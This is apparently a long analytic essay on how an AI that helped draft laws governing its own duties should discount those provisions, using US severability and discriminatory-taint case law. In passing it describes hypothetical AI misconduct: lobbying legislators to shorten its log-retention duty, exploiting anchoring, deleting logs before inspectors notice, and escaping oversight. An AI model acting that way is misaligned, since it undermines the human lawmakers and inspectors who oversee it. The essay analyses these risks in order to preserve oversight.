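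Texas's electoral maps are an example of a draft that other people reworked before it became law. Texas drew maps in 2011 that were never used and that a federal court later found discriminatory. The court drew its own maps for the 2012 elections, based partly on the legislature's, and in 2013 the legislature adopted the court's maps with very small changes. The lower court still required Texas to show that its legislature had removed the taint of the 2011 maps.

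In *Abbott v. Perez* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was a mistake. Past discrimination cannot condemn a later law "in the manner of original sin", and challengers must prove that the 2013 legislature itself meant to discriminate. The Court stressed that Texas had enacted maps from a court instructed to leave out any legal defects, rather than re-enacting its 2011 plan.

The 2011 maps resemble an AI's draft in that they influenced the final text without ever taking effect, so the ruling gives some support for treating a thorough rewrite as a fresh start. But the court that redrew the maps knew about the defect and had orders to remove it, whereas a committee that changes 6 months to 12 may not know there is one. An AI also cannot rely much on the presumption that legislators act in good faith, because legislators acting in good faith can still adopt the AI's idea.

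### What a legislature has to know

Lawyers have argued about whether a legislature must confront a law's history to cure the defect. The main American example is the law that makes it a crime to re-enter the United States after deportation. Congress first passed it in 1929, and courts generally accept that racism motivated it. Congress re-enacted it in 1952.

Many federal judges have rejected challenges to the re-entry law. According to Araiza, some of them noted that over twenty years had passed and that only thirty members of the 1929 Congress were still serving in 1952. He thinks such counts can mislead, and cites the law professor Rebecca Aviel's example of a voter identification law that passes with every Republican in favour and every Democrat against. If the issue still divides the parties the same way years later, new Republican members may be stand-ins for the old ones.

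This problem could be worse with AI. If copies of the same AI system advise each new legislature, the ideas could keep coming from the same source even after all the members have changed.

Judges also disagreed about how similar the two re-entry laws were. Some found the 1952 version milder. In *United States v. Carrillo-Lopez* (2021), a trial judge in Nevada found it essentially the same, except for a change that made prosecution easier. She held the law unconstitutional because Congress had never tried to grapple with the law's racist history. An appeals court reversed her decision in 2023, but it still illustrates a demanding standard for cure.

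Araiza takes an intermediate position. He thinks that if a legislature acknowledges a law's tainted history and deliberates about it before re-enacting the law, it has a strong claim to have cured the defect. In his view, showing that the legislature never did so should help challengers but should not shift the burden of proof to the government. He admits that judges may be poorly placed to decide how much deliberation is enough.

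### Taint without bad motives

All these tests depend on what legislators intended. *Discriminatory Taint* (Murray, 2022) proposes a test that instead defines taint as an objective relationship between two policies, in which the later policy keeps the operative core of the earlier one. Taint can exist even if the people who adopted the later policy had entirely good motives.

Murray treats taint as a reason for courts to examine a law more closely, not as enough to invalidate it. The state can first show that the law no longer places a significantly heavier burden on the group the old policy targeted. If the state can't show this, it must explain why it can't remove the burden and why its need for the law outweighs the harm. Murray wants courts to distinguish states that have purged an old policy from those that have laundered it by continuing it in an acceptable form.

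Murray's approach is the easiest to adapt to an AI, whose influence also doesn't depend on bad motives. The core of the AI's proposal was a shorter period for keeping logs. Section 2 keeps that core, so it still lightens the AI's duty, which is the effect that makes the influence suspicious. Under an adapted version of Murray's test, section 2 would need its own justification, such as evidence that investigators hardly ever use logs more than a year old.

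The test also explains why the amount of rewriting matters less than it might seem to. Legislators who studied s1 closely and had good reasons of their own for excluding supervised systems could remove the AI's influence without changing a word. But if they replaced every word without asking whether supervised systems should be exempt, they would only hide that influence.

### When would a committee's rewriting end the AI's influence?

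Rewriting may never end the AI's causal influence on s2, so it is more useful to ask when that influence stops being a good reason to discount s2. No court has answered this question, but the cases suggest four conditions.

One is independent deliberation, which the judges in *Cotton* thought had cured Mississippi's list. In the example act, legislators doubled the period the AI had asked for and refused to end human approval of payments, so they did not approve whatever it sent them. But their deliberation was independent only if their information was also independent of the AI. If the committee's only estimate of storage costs came from the AI, members may have argued at length about figures that favoured a shorter period.

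Legislators should also have known the source. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in a 2020 case on juries that a law may be free of taint where a legislature "actually confronts a law's tawdry past". The AI sent its proposal for s2 to a single legislator, and the committee may have thought that this colleague wrote the bill. Even if members knew that an AI had drafted it, they would also need to know that this AI had to keep the logs and would gain from keeping fewer of them, because that interest should have made them cautious.

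The dissenters in the Fifth Circuit would add that the people voting need a real alternative. For s2, the obvious one is the old 24-month period. If a member proposed keeping it and the committee voted that down, the condition is clearly met. If members argued only about whether the period should be 6 or 12 months, they were like the residents in Graves's example, who could choose the height of the wall but could not remove it.

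The last candidate is a fresh vote on the clause. This would be much better evidence of support for s2 than the final vote on the example act, because some members voted for s2 only in exchange for s4. The Fifth Circuit's objection to item-by-item voting does not apply, since the AI would not be telling the legislature how to vote. If there was no separate vote, the AI would keep its logs for longer. But legislatures seldom vote on single clauses, so an AI that insisted on a separate vote would hardly ever accept that its influence had ended. It makes more sense to treat a separate vote as one way of proving that members had a real alternative.

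Knowledge of the source and a real alternative seem to be the most essential conditions. If a committee knew what the AI stood to gain, considered keeping 24 months, and chose 12 on evidence from other people, the AI has little reason left to discount s2.

A legislature could also meet these conditions after the act has passed. If it reviewed the retention period five years later, with full knowledge of where s2 came from, and voted to keep it at 12 months, the AI should accept s2. A review that ended without a decision, like the one in Mississippi, would be weaker evidence, because legislatures leave laws alone for many reasons, including lack of time.

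### The anchoring objection

Even a committee that meets all four conditions may be influenced by the AI's proposal when it chooses a number. People's estimates drift towards the first figure they hear, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A committee that starts from the AI's proposal of 6 months may think 12 is strict, but it might have compromised on 18 if the AI had proposed 12. An AI that understood this and wanted 12 months could propose 6 and let the committee feel that it had won.

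But this objection would imply that no human decision could ever end an AI's influence. It would also apply to any draft by a human lobbyist, and the 24 months in the old law must have been an anchor too. The court cases don't measure how strong the anchoring effect is on legislators who have staff, opposing witnesses and time to think.

The AI can partly address the problem by looking for a reason for choosing 12 months that does not depend on its proposal of 6. If investigators told the committee that they need logs for a year, members could have arrived at 12 from any starting point. If the minutes record only a compromise between 6 and 24, the number still depends on what the AI asked for, and the AI should keep discounting s2.

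## What if the influenced clause and the rest of the act depend on each other?

If the AI that influenced the example act discounts s2, which sets the 12-month period for keeping logs, it still has to decide whether to discount any other section. A section can depend on others in at least four ways.

| Dependence | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A provision uses a term that another provision defines | s2, s3 and s4 all use "agent", which s1 defines |
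| Operational | A duty needs a body or procedure that another provision sets up | s3 needs s4 if agents must send their incident reports to the inspectorate |
| Interpretive | A provision changes how people read another provision | s1 may affect which incidents an agent has to report under s3 |
| Political | A provision passed only because another one did | s4 passed in exchange for votes for s2 |

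An AI can usually find definitional and operational dependence in the text. Interpretive dependence takes more legal judgement to identify, and political dependence may not appear there.

### A removal procedure

For definitional and operational dependence, the AI can follow a simple procedure:

1. Draw every provision as a point, including older provisions that the act affects.
2. Draw an arrow from each provision to whatever it needs in order to apply.
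3. Remove the influenced provisions.
4. Remove any provision that has lost something it needs, unless other law supplies it.
5. Repeat step 4 until a round removes nothing.

Let R₀ be the set of influenced provisions. Each later set Rₖ₊₁ contains everything in Rₖ plus every provision that depends on something only provisions in Rₖ could supply. The procedure stops when Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ. With n provisions, this takes at most n rounds, because every round except the last adds at least one provision to the set. The order in which the AI checks provisions makes no difference, as long as disregarding a provision never revives older law.

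In the example act, s2, s3 and s4 depend on the definition of "agent" in s1. The older rule on payments and the old 24-month rule on logs also need a definition of "agent". The AI works under another AI's supervision, so s1 excludes it from every duty on agents.

| What the AI removes first | What falls next | The AI's remaining duties |
|---|---|---|
| s2 | Nothing | None, because s1 still excludes it |
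| s1 and s2, if the old definition does not return | s3, s4 and the older rules on logs and payments | None |
| s1 and s2, if the old definition returns | Nothing | Keep logs for 24 months, report incidents, answer inspectors, get approval for large payments |

The last two rows start from the same two sections, yet the AI ends up with no duties in one and all of them in the other. The last row is surely the right result. Section 3 needs some definition of "agent", but it doesn't need the one that the AI wrote. So the AI should draw the arrow to the thing a provision needs and then check whether anything else supplies it. (Which law should fill the gap is a separate question.)

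Operational dependence can also spread a mistake from one provision to another. Suppose s3 requires agents to send reports to the inspectorate set up by s4. If the AI wrongly concluded that it should disregard s4, there would be nobody to receive the reports, so s3 could not operate either, even though the AI had no influence on what s3 says.

Some provisions depend on each other. A rule that agents must hold a licence requires an office that issues licences, and the office has no work without the rule. If the AI influenced either one, the procedure removes both. Any group of provisions that depend on one another in a circle is therefore kept or removed as a whole.

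### How much does a provision have to need?

The procedure gives very different results depending on the standard for deciding whether one provision needs another. American judges have used both a strict standard and a loose one.

The Supreme Court's *United States v. Booker* (2005) is fairly close to the strict one. The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 made federal judges choose sentences from ranges in official guidelines. A jury convicted Booker of possessing at least 50 grams of crack cocaine with intent to distribute, after hearing that he had 92.5 grams. Given his criminal record, the guidelines set a range of 210 to 262 months in prison. The judge then found that he had possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. Those findings raised the minimum to 360 months, which is the sentence Booker got.

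The Court held that this violated his right to a jury trial, because the guidelines were binding and the longer sentence rested on facts that no jury had found. It removed the section that made the guidelines binding, along with a section on how appeals courts should review sentences, which depended on the guidelines being binding. It left the rest of the act in force, except for cross-references to those two sections. Removing the second section left appeals courts without a standard of review, so the Court inferred one from the rest of the act and from past practice.

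The later steps in *Booker* were this mechanical, but to decide where to start, the Court had to ask what Congress would have wanted. The Court could have kept the guidelines binding and required juries to find the extra facts. Justice Stephen Breyer's majority thought Congress would have preferred no act to that version, and advisory guidelines to no act. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the ruling on jury trials, dissented from this part. Ruth Bader Ginsburg was the only justice who joined both majorities.

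The loose standard comes from the Supreme Court's *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), on the Affordable Care Act. The majority left almost all of the act in force. Four justices argued in a joint dissent that two central provisions were invalid: the requirement to buy health insurance, and the expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. They concluded that the other 900 or so pages had to be struck down as well.

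The dissenters thought the remaining provisions had to work as Congress intended, not just coherently, and that Congress had intended to share the costs and benefits of near-universal insurance among everyone involved.

| Provision | Why the dissenters would have removed it |
|---|---|
| New rules and taxes for insurers | They would cost insurers about $700 billion over ten years, and the two invalid provisions were supposed to bring in about as much |
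| Cuts of over $200 billion in payments to hospitals | Hospitals could afford the cuts only if fewer patients were uninsured |
| Subsidies for buying insurance | Subsidies could become much larger if insurers could charge sick people more |
| Exchanges, the marketplaces for insurance | Few people would use them without subsidies |
| Payments by employers who offer no insurance | An employer owes a payment only if an employee buys subsidised insurance on an exchange |

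Only the last row shows operational dependence in the strict sense, because without exchanges nothing could trigger the payment. A court could have applied the hospital cuts without the rest of the act, even if some hospitals had then closed. The $700 billion estimates came from a brief by economists, and the dissenters accepted that the true costs might be higher or lower. They treated this uncertainty as a reason to strike down more of the act, because they didn't think judges should impose risks that Congress had not chosen.

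Baude thinks the dissenters may have applied the usual test without its presumption in favour of keeping the rest of the act. He also points out that nothing in the act explicitly made its other provisions conditional on the requirement to buy insurance. In a 2021 dissent, Justice Samuel Alito argued that the act's findings did link them, by calling the requirement "essential" and repeatedly describing the provisions as working "together". Baude rejects this argument. A finding that two provisions work well together seems very different from an instruction to drop one if the other fails.

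An AI has good reason to use the strict standard. Under the loose one, it could argue that legislators accepted a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents only because s2 made keeping logs cheaper, or that they planned the inspectors' workload around 12 months of logs. An AI could easily think of such a link between almost any two sections of an act, and in the example act each link would free it from another duty.

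The dissenters also argued for removing everything at once on practical grounds. Separate lawsuits over each provision might take decades, they said, and governments and businesses ought to know immediately whether the law stands. These concerns matter less for an AI, which can work out its own duties without a lawsuit and whose decision leaves the act in force for everyone else.

### When one clause changes the meaning of another

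The Supreme Court's *King v. Burwell* (2015) was about the same health care act, but no one claimed that any provision was invalid. The act combined three reforms. Insurers had to accept everyone and could not charge people more because of their health. Most people had to have insurance, unless it would cost more than 8% of their income. Tax credits made insurance cheaper.

In the 1990s several states tried the rules for insurers without the other reforms. People waited until they were ill to buy insurance, premiums rose, even fewer people bought it, and insurers left the market. Massachusetts avoided this "death spiral" in 2006 by combining all three reforms, and Congress followed its example.

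But Congress offered the tax credits only to people who bought insurance through "an Exchange established by the State". By 2015 only 16 states and the District of Columbia had set up their own exchanges, and the federal government ran the others. Four people in Virginia, which had a federal exchange, argued that they could not receive credits. Without credits, insurance would cost more than 8% of their income, so they would not have to buy it.

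If they were right, many other people in those states would be exempt too, and only the rules for insurers would fully apply, the situation that had caused the death spirals. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the credits were also available on federal exchanges. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, accepted that the plain-meaning arguments were strong but found the phrase ambiguous when read with the rest of the act. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, finding the phrase unambiguous.

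An AI can therefore change what a provision requires by disregarding another provision, even if it keeps every word of the first. Suppose the AI that supervises our agent reads s3 alongside s1. It may conclude that it has to report incidents caused by the systems below it, since s1 exempts those systems and otherwise nobody would report. If it had influenced s1 and disregarded that section, it would treat those systems as agents with their own duty to report, and might decide that it had no duty to report for them. But s1 remains valid, so those systems may not report either.

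No court has had to decide how an AI should read the provisions around a clause it discounts. A sensible starting point is to read s3 as a court would, in the context of the whole act. The supervising AI would then keep reporting, and the worst result would be two reports of the same incident.

An AI can use a clause it influenced to understand the provisions around it, but not to narrow its own duties under them. For example, a judge might read the inspectors' powers in s4 as covering only the last 12 months of logs, because s2 requires agents to keep no more than that. If our AI discounts s2 and holds 24 months of logs, it should not use s2 to refuse a request for the older ones.

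### A bargain in numbers

A small model of a vote illustrates political dependence. Suppose the legislature has 100 members in three blocs, X, Y and Z, and a package needs 51 votes to pass. Each bloc votes for any package whose total value to it is positive. X wants shorter retention, Y wants inspectors, and Z wants neither.

| Package | Value to X (40 votes) | Value to Y (35 votes) | Value to Z (25 votes) | Votes in favour |
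|---|---|---|---|---|
| s2 alone | +3 | −1 | −1 | 40, fails |
| s4 alone | −1 | +3 | −1 | 35, fails |
| s2 and s4 | +2 | +2 | −2 | 75, passes |

This is a logroll, a bargain in which legislators vote for each other's provisions so that provisions that would fail alone pass together. The two severability tests now give opposite results for s4. It passes the operability test because inspectors can do their work however long agents keep their logs, but it fails the intent test because only 35 members would have voted for it without s2.

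The size of the majority is also weak evidence of whether the bargain was a good one. If we multiply each bloc's value by its votes, the package is worth 80 + 70 − 50 = 100. If Z valued each section at −4 instead of −1, the total would be 80 + 70 − 200 = −50, but the vote would still be 75 to 25.

The dissenters in the health care case thought Congress had made many such bargains. They argued that cutting Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, was so unpopular that Congress would hardly have done it except to pay for the rest of the act. They also pointed to provisions that favoured particular states, such as Medicare coverage for people exposed to asbestos from a mine in Libby, Montana. The Senate majority leader, Harry Reid, had said he didn't know of any senator who didn't have something important to them in the bill.

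The dissenters called the act a "Christmas tree", a law on which legislators hang unrelated provisions as ornaments, and held that "when the tree no longer exists the ornaments are superfluous". A rule requiring chain restaurants to display nutritional information would probably have worked on its own. The dissenters would still have struck it down, because they saw no reason to believe Congress would have passed it separately. By the same reasoning, nursing mothers would have lost their right to break time at work.

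The Christmas tree rule does not help with s4. In the model, neither s2 nor s4 is the tree, since each passed only because of the other. The rule seems too broad even for the health care act, since some minor provisions might well have passed alone, as the dissenters' own reasoning allows.

There is a better reason for an AI to keep s4. When a court invalidates s2, bloc X loses what it bargained for and still has to accept the inspectors. X loses very little if one AI discounts s2, because every other agent may still delete its logs after 12 months. The AI keeps its own logs for longer, and only the people who use it lose the shorter retention period. Political dependence is therefore a much weaker reason for an AI to drop s4 than for a court to do so.

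This argument gets weaker as more agents discount the same law. If most agents in the country were copies of one model, and all of them discounted s2, hardly any logs would be deleted after 12 months, and X would have got almost nothing in return for its votes. Even then, dropping s4 would be an odd remedy, because it would take inspectors away from Y without giving X the shorter retention period it wanted.

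### Why evidence of a bargain is often missing

In the model, we know each bloc's preferences, but an AI looking at a real act would usually see only the final vote. Suppose X had valued s4 at +1 instead of −1. Section 4 would then have passed alone with 75 votes, from X and Y, and the combined package would have passed with votes from the same members. The official result for the package would be identical in both cases, although s4 depended on s2 only when X valued s4 at −1.

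Separate votes would settle whether the sections depended on each other for support, but legislators who have made a bargain have good reason to avoid them. If one section came up alone, members who had agreed to it only in exchange for something else would be tempted to vote against it. The concession they received may also be in a different bill, or be a promise about next year's budget. Members' explanations are not very reliable, because someone who voted for an unpopular section will want to say it was necessary to get a popular one passed.

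Legislators could write their bargain into the act with an inseverability clause, but they seldom do. Baude cites law professor Abbe Gluck's search of American federal statutes, which found only nine. The four dissenting justices had extensive briefs on an act that the country had argued about for years, and they still concluded that they had "no reliable basis" for knowing which parts would have passed on their own.

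An AI will rarely have evidence of whether s4 would have passed alone or was part of a bargain, so its default will determine what it does in nearly every case. It seems safer to keep s4 unless there is clear evidence of a bargain than to drop it unless the AI can show that it would have passed alone. An AI that wrongly keeps s4 only answers some inspectors it might have ignored, but one that wrongly drops it breaks a valid law and escapes oversight that humans chose to impose.

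The default is harder to choose when the traded provision lightens the AI's duties. Suppose Y had agreed to support s2 only in exchange for a clause that excused agents from reporting minor incidents. The AI never asked for this exemption, but it would not have passed without s2, and the AI now benefits from it. The AI could lawfully report minor incidents anyway. But if it did so without any evidence of a bargain, it would have to refuse every relaxation in any act it had influenced, including those that humans wanted for their own reasons. It seems better to require specific evidence first, such as a recorded vote in which the exemption failed on its own before someone combined it with s2.

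### Provisions that are defective only in combination

In the cases so far, the AI has known which provision to start from. But sometimes two provisions are each acceptable alone, and the defect appears only when both are in force.

In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Bd* (2010), the Supreme Court considered a board that Congress had created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a set of accounting reforms. The Securities and Exchange Commission appointed the board's five members and could dismiss them only for good cause. The President could dismiss the commissioners only for good cause. The Court accepted that either limit alone would have been constitutional, but held that the two together left the President with too little control.

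The Court removed the limit on dismissing board members and kept the rest of the act. It did so although the act had no severability clause, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court ‘Reinvigorates’ Separation of Powers with Ruling on SOX Board Removals*. The Court mentioned other solutions, such as taking away the board's enforcement powers, but said this kind of "editorial freedom" belonged to Congress.

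Baude replies that the Court had made a choice anyway. He describes the general problem as two statutory requirements, A and B, and a constitutional one, where any two can apply together but not all three. The Constitution has to be one of the two that apply, but it doesn't determine whether the other is A or B. The choice in *Free Enterprise Fund* was especially open because no statute protected the commissioners from dismissal. Everyone in the case had agreed that they were protected, but the Court could have solved the problem by reading the law to give them no protection.

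*Barr*, the case about automated phone calls, had the same structure, because the ban and the exception were each valid alone. The Court dropped the exception partly because it was a later amendment. Baude points out that the Court would have kept the exception and dropped the ban if it had applied a more general rule of interpretation, that the later of two conflicting laws prevails.

### Two harmless clauses about logs

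An AI could cause a similar problem with two modest proposals. Suppose that the legislature adopts both of these, the second a year after the first:

- The summary clause lets an agent replace a full log with a short summary after 30 days, to save storage.
- The waiting clause stops inspectors from requesting a log until 60 days after the events in it, so that companies can finish their own inquiries first.

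With only the summary clause, inspectors could still see the full log during the first 30 days, and with only the waiting clause, they could see it from day 60. Together, the two clauses let agents keep inspectors from ever seeing a full log.

An AI that examined its influence one clause at a time would find nothing wrong with either clause. It should instead compare each of its duties under the current law with what that duty would be if none of its proposals had passed. This comparison would reveal the problem, although the AI might then have to search for the combination of provisions that caused it. That search could be large, because twenty influenced provisions form 190 pairs and more than a million possible groups.

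Once the AI has found the pair, it has to decide which clause to disregard. Baude considers several methods judges could use to choose, and these lead to different answers here too.

| Way of choosing | Clause to disregard |
|---|---|
| Ask which clause legislators would rather have kept | Unknown without evidence of what they wanted |
| Drop the later amendment | The waiting clause |
| Let the later law prevail | The summary clause |
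| Keep whichever clause has already taken effect | The waiting clause, if the AI has already replaced its logs |

The last of these is particularly unsuitable for an AI. Baude himself notes that it can let the executive branch choose between two statutes by acting on one first. An AI could do the same by deleting its full logs before anyone noticed the problem.

An AI could also disregard both clauses, which judges try to avoid doing, but it doesn't need to in this case. The waiting clause protects companies, so an AI that handed over logs early would be giving up its user's protection. The summary clause only permits the AI to keep less, so the AI can ignore it, keep its full logs and let inspectors request them from day 60. If the legislature had instead required summaries to protect the privacy of people named in the logs, the AI could not keep full logs without breaking the law. It would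 then be better to disregard the waiting clause and ask its user to allow early access.

The same problem can arise if two AI systems from different developers each propose one of the clauses. Each can then say that its own proposal was harmless. The AI that proposed the summary clause should still judge it against all the law in force, including the waiting clause, which it did not influence. Likewise, the AI behind s1 should judge that section together with the older rule on payments.

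## What law applies in place of the part that is disregarded?

An AI that disregards a provision is still subject to the rest of the law. If it disregards a duty and no other law covers the subject, it may do as it likes. If it disregards a permission, the prohibition that the permission had relaxed applies again. Courts are in the same position when they find part of a statute unconstitutional, and on Baude's account they apply whatever valid law is left.

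In the example act, we have mostly assumed that the older law applies again, so an AI that disregards s2 (12 months of logs) has to keep its logs for 24 months. We need to defend that assumption because other answers are possible.

### The text before the amendment

The main American authority for going back to older law is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Frost v. Corporation Commission* (1929). W. A. Frost ran a cotton gin, a plant that separates cotton fibre from seeds, in Durant, Oklahoma. State law required a licence to run a gin, and applicants had to show that the public needed the gin. In 1925 the legislature added an exception that required the state to license a cooperative gin if 100 local citizens and taxpayers signed a petition for it. A cooperative company in Durant applied with such a petition, and Frost sued to block the licence.

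The Court held that the exception was unconstitutional because it favoured the company over its competitors without a good reason. An invalid amendment cannot change the statute it amends, so the older text still applied, and the company had to show a public need like anyone else. This was so even though the legislature had added the exception by re-enacting the whole section with the new words in it.

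That last point is relevant to s2, which repeats the old sentence about logs and changes only the number. In the Fifth Circuit's view of Mississippi's voting list, re-enacting a text permanently replaces the old version, but under *Frost* the old version returns if the change was defective.

The Court would have decided differently if the exception had been in the original statute, because no legislature would then have voted to make these cooperatives show a public need. Removing the exception would have imposed a burden on them that the legislature had expressly rejected, so the whole section would have been invalid.

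This distinction matters for s1, which excludes systems supervised by another AI from the definition of "agent". The old rules on logs and payments predate s1, so they can return with the old definition. But s3 (incident reports) and s4 (inspectors) passed together with s1. If the AI applies the old definition to them, s3 will cover supervised systems, which the legislators who voted for it had excluded. A court that followed *Frost* would probably not allow this.

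The Court did not want to impose a duty without the legislature's authority. An AI has less reason to worry about this, because a supervised AI that reports its incidents is only doing something it may normally do anyway. But sometimes a report is lawful only because the law requires it. If an incident involves a customer's confidential data, an agent covered by s3 can disclose the data because the statute requires it to, but an exempt system that did so might breach a contract or a privacy law. The exempt system should then leave out the confidential details unless the customer agrees to their disclosure.

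It may also be unclear which older version should return. Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting in *Frost*, pointed out that Oklahoma's 1915 licensing law had an exception for petitions from fifty farmers. The legislature removed it in 1923 and added an exception for cooperatives two years later. So the Court restored the 1923 version, which was stricter than the original.

Going back to the previous version of a provision is enough only if the AI did not influence that version too. Suppose the previous retention period was 24 months, but the legislature had cut it from 36 because of an earlier proposal from the same AI. The AI would then have to go back to the 36-month period.

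### Repealing a repeal

The rule on repealing a repeal seems to lead to the opposite result. Suppose that act A creates a duty, act B repeals A, and act C repeals B. Under section 108 of title 1 of the United States Code and the United Kingdom's Interpretation Act 1978, A does not return unless C expressly revives it. If an AI treated s2 as though the legislature had repealed it, the 12-month duty would end and the 24-month duty would not return, so the AI could delete its logs immediately.

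The two rules don't conflict, because act B was valid and ended A, whereas Oklahoma's exception never had any legal effect. Legislators who pass act C can also revive A if they want to. A court that finds an amendment invalid has no similar choice, because it isn't choosing a new policy.

Discounting section 2 resembles both situations. Section 2 is valid, so it did end the 24-month rule, as act B ended A. But the AI discounts section 2 so that its own influence won't change its duties, and losing the 24-month duty would change them. The AI therefore has to disregard both the new rule and the repeal of the old one, as with the European bans on animal testing. Designers should state that older law applies again, so that the AI doesn't have to choose between the two rules.

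They should also specify when it returns. An AI may discover its influence on s2 only after deleting logs that were 13 months old. Those deletions were lawful and the AI can't undo them, so the 24-month period should apply only to the logs it still has.

### Replacements that the legislature wrote in advance

Legislators can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing the replacement themselves. In *Coercing the Judiciary, Hypothetically and Kansas-Style* (2015), Dorf summarises his 2007 article *Fallback Law*, which is about provisions that take effect if a court finds another provision invalid. He calls them substitutive when they replace the invalid provision with a new rule, and he found a fair number of them in American law.

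The most famous example, according to Baude, is in the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, which gave an official the power to determine automatic spending cuts. When the Supreme Court struck down that power in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), a fallback provision took effect that left the cuts to a vote in Congress.

The example act could contain a similar provision: "An agent that influenced section 2 must keep action logs for at least 24 months." An AI that followed it would be obeying enacted law, so it would not need a theory of discounting. The legislature could also choose 18 months, a period that appears in no earlier law. But the legislature would have to decide who determines whether an AI influenced section 2. If the provision depended on a finding by the inspectorate, an AI could keep using the shorter period until the inspectorate investigated.

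Some fallback provisions are threats, which Dorf calls coercive. In his 2007 article he could find only one arguable example, so he invented others, such as a law that would cut funding for air force parachutes if courts struck down the military's "Don't Ask, Don't Tell" policy. In 2015 Kansas enacted a real one, which would end funding for the state's courts if they invalidated a law that reorganised them. Dorf thinks the Kansas provision is invalid because judges who fear for their funding are not impartial. Baude is more tolerant. He thinks judges have a duty to ignore the threat, so a legislature may threaten anything it could lawfully do directly.

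A harsh fallback provision for AI could discourage honesty. If an AI that influenced s2 had to keep its logs for 20 years, its developer would have a strong reason not to look for that influence or keep the drafting records that would reveal it. A 24-month period gives the developer much less reason to hide the influence, because the AI previously had to keep its logs for the same period.

### Extending or withdrawing a benefit

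If a law unfairly gives a benefit to only one of two groups, a court can extend the benefit to both or withdraw it from both. The Supreme Court usually prefers to extend it, but it withdrew the benefit in *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017). The case was about children born abroad to unmarried parents, only one of whom was an American citizen. An American mother could pass on her citizenship if she had previously lived in the United States for one year. An American father needed ten years when Luis Morales-Santana was born, and Congress later reduced this to five.

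The Court agreed with Morales-Santana that the difference was unconstitutional, but it did not give him citizenship. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg regarded the longer period as the general rule and the one-year period as an exception, and concluded that Congress would have given up the exception. Mothers would also need five years in future. In *Frost* the cooperative likewise lost its advantage over other businesses, and in *Barr* debt collectors lost their exception from the ban on automated calls.

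This reasoning gives some support for restoring the old definition of "agent". The general rule was that agents have duties, and s1 exempted supervised systems, so an AI that influenced s1 should give up the exemption and follow the general rule.

However, these courts were removing an inequality, whereas an AI that discounts a law creates one. If it discounts s2, it keeps its logs for 24 months while its competitors keep theirs for 12. It cannot impose the longer period on its competitors, and if it adopted the shorter one, it would no longer be discounting s2. The AI's users pay for the extra storage, although they may have had nothing to do with its proposals. That cost is probably small for logs, but it could be large if the AI had to go back to getting human approval for every payment above $1,000.

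### How a deletion created a 400-year rule

If an AI disregards pieces of text smaller than a whole section or exception, the words that remain may form a rule that nobody enacted. Something similar can happen in Wisconsin, where the governor can approve spending bills "in whole or in part". According to the Associated Press (2025), it is the only state whose governor can create new meaning by striking words, numbers and punctuation from such a bill.

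In 2023 Governor Tony Evers proposed raising the limit on the revenue school districts could collect per pupil. The legislature passed a smaller increase for "the 2023–24 school year and the 2024–25 school year". Evers struck out words, digits and a dash, leaving "2023–2425".

| Version | Increase for 2023–24 | Increase for 2024–25 | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor's proposal | $350 | $650 | Increases linked to inflation |
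| Legislature's bill | $325 | $325 | No increase |
| Law after the veto | $325 | $325 | $325 a year until 2425 |

The state senate voted to override the veto, but the other house did not hold a vote, so the 400 extra years became law.

In *Lemieux v. Evers* (2025), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld, by four votes to three, a governor's partial veto that extended a provision from two years to 402. The court's precedents require the text left after a veto to be a "complete, entire, and workable law" on a related subject, but they do not limit how far it can depart from the legislature's policy. Two taxpayers had argued that 402 years cannot be part of two years. They relied on a 1995 case in which the court let a governor replace $350,000 with $250,000 because the smaller amount was part of the larger one. Three of the four justices in the majority answered that this reasoning applied only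 to amounts of money that a bill sets aside for spending. Justice Brian Hagedorn dissented, objecting that the legislature had never proposed or passed the new law.

Voters have restricted this power several times. According to WUWM's *Wisconsin partial veto referendum passes* (2026), they stopped governors in 1990 from crossing out single letters to make new words, and in 2008 they limited the joining of parts of different sentences. In November 2026 they barred governors from using the partial veto to create or increase a tax or fee, with 50.7% voting in favour, according to Isthmus' *2-1 count on constitutional referendums* (2026). The new amendment doesn't stop a governor from deleting digits for other purposes.

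The operability test from *Alaska Airlines* would not prevent this problem either. An AI that could disregard single characters might strike the 1 from "12 months" in s2, leaving a duty to keep logs for 2 months. The altered sentence would pass the test because it is complete and workable, but an AI that followed it would break the law, since s2 still requires 12 months.

Deletion can also make a law too broad. If the AI strikes the exclusion from s1, an agent becomes any "software system that acts for a person". This differs from both the old definition and the new one, and it might cover a spam filter.

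Fish (2016) argues in *Judicial Amendment of Statutes* that courts rewrite unconstitutional statutes whether they delete words, add them or read them contrary to their apparent meaning. In another article, Fish (2016) concludes that none of these methods intrudes on the legislature more than the others, so judges should choose the one that best preserves the legislature's goals. The Wisconsin veto supports the first part of that conclusion, because adding "for 400 more years" would have had much the same effect as the deletions.

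But preserving the legislature's goals would not work well for discounting. The legislature's goal in s2 was to shorten the retention period, and the AI helped give it that goal. A replacement that preserved the goal would also preserve the AI's influence.

It is safer to require that the replacement be text a legislature enacted. The Wisconsin court reached a similar result in another case in 2025. McCarthy (2025), in *Developments in the Governor's Partial Veto Authority*, explains that Evers had partially vetoed a literacy bill even though the bill set aside no money and the partial veto covers only bills that do. The justices unanimously held that the bill was in force as the legislature had drafted it.

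### The law that would have passed without the AI

If the AI had done nothing, legislators might have chosen neither the old law nor the new one. Counterfactual law is the law they would have enacted without the AI's influence. In principle it is the most accurate replacement, because it removes everything the AI changed and nothing else. If the committee was already moving towards 18 months when the AI sent its proposal, the counterfactual period is 18 months, and an AI that goes back to 24 reverses part of a decision humans would have made anyway.

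Courts don't usually replace an invalid law in this way, and Gorod (2013), in *The Collateral Consequences of Ex Post Judicial Review*, thinks their failure to do so causes serious problems. Legislators decide which laws to pass by looking at the laws they already have. If law Z achieves their goal, they won't also pass law Y, so when a court strikes down Z, they have neither. Her main example is *Citizens United* (2010), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on certain election spending by corporations and unions. Congress had relied on the ban instead of passing stricter disclosure rules or limits on foreign involvement, which it might have wanted if it had known that corporations could spend this money.

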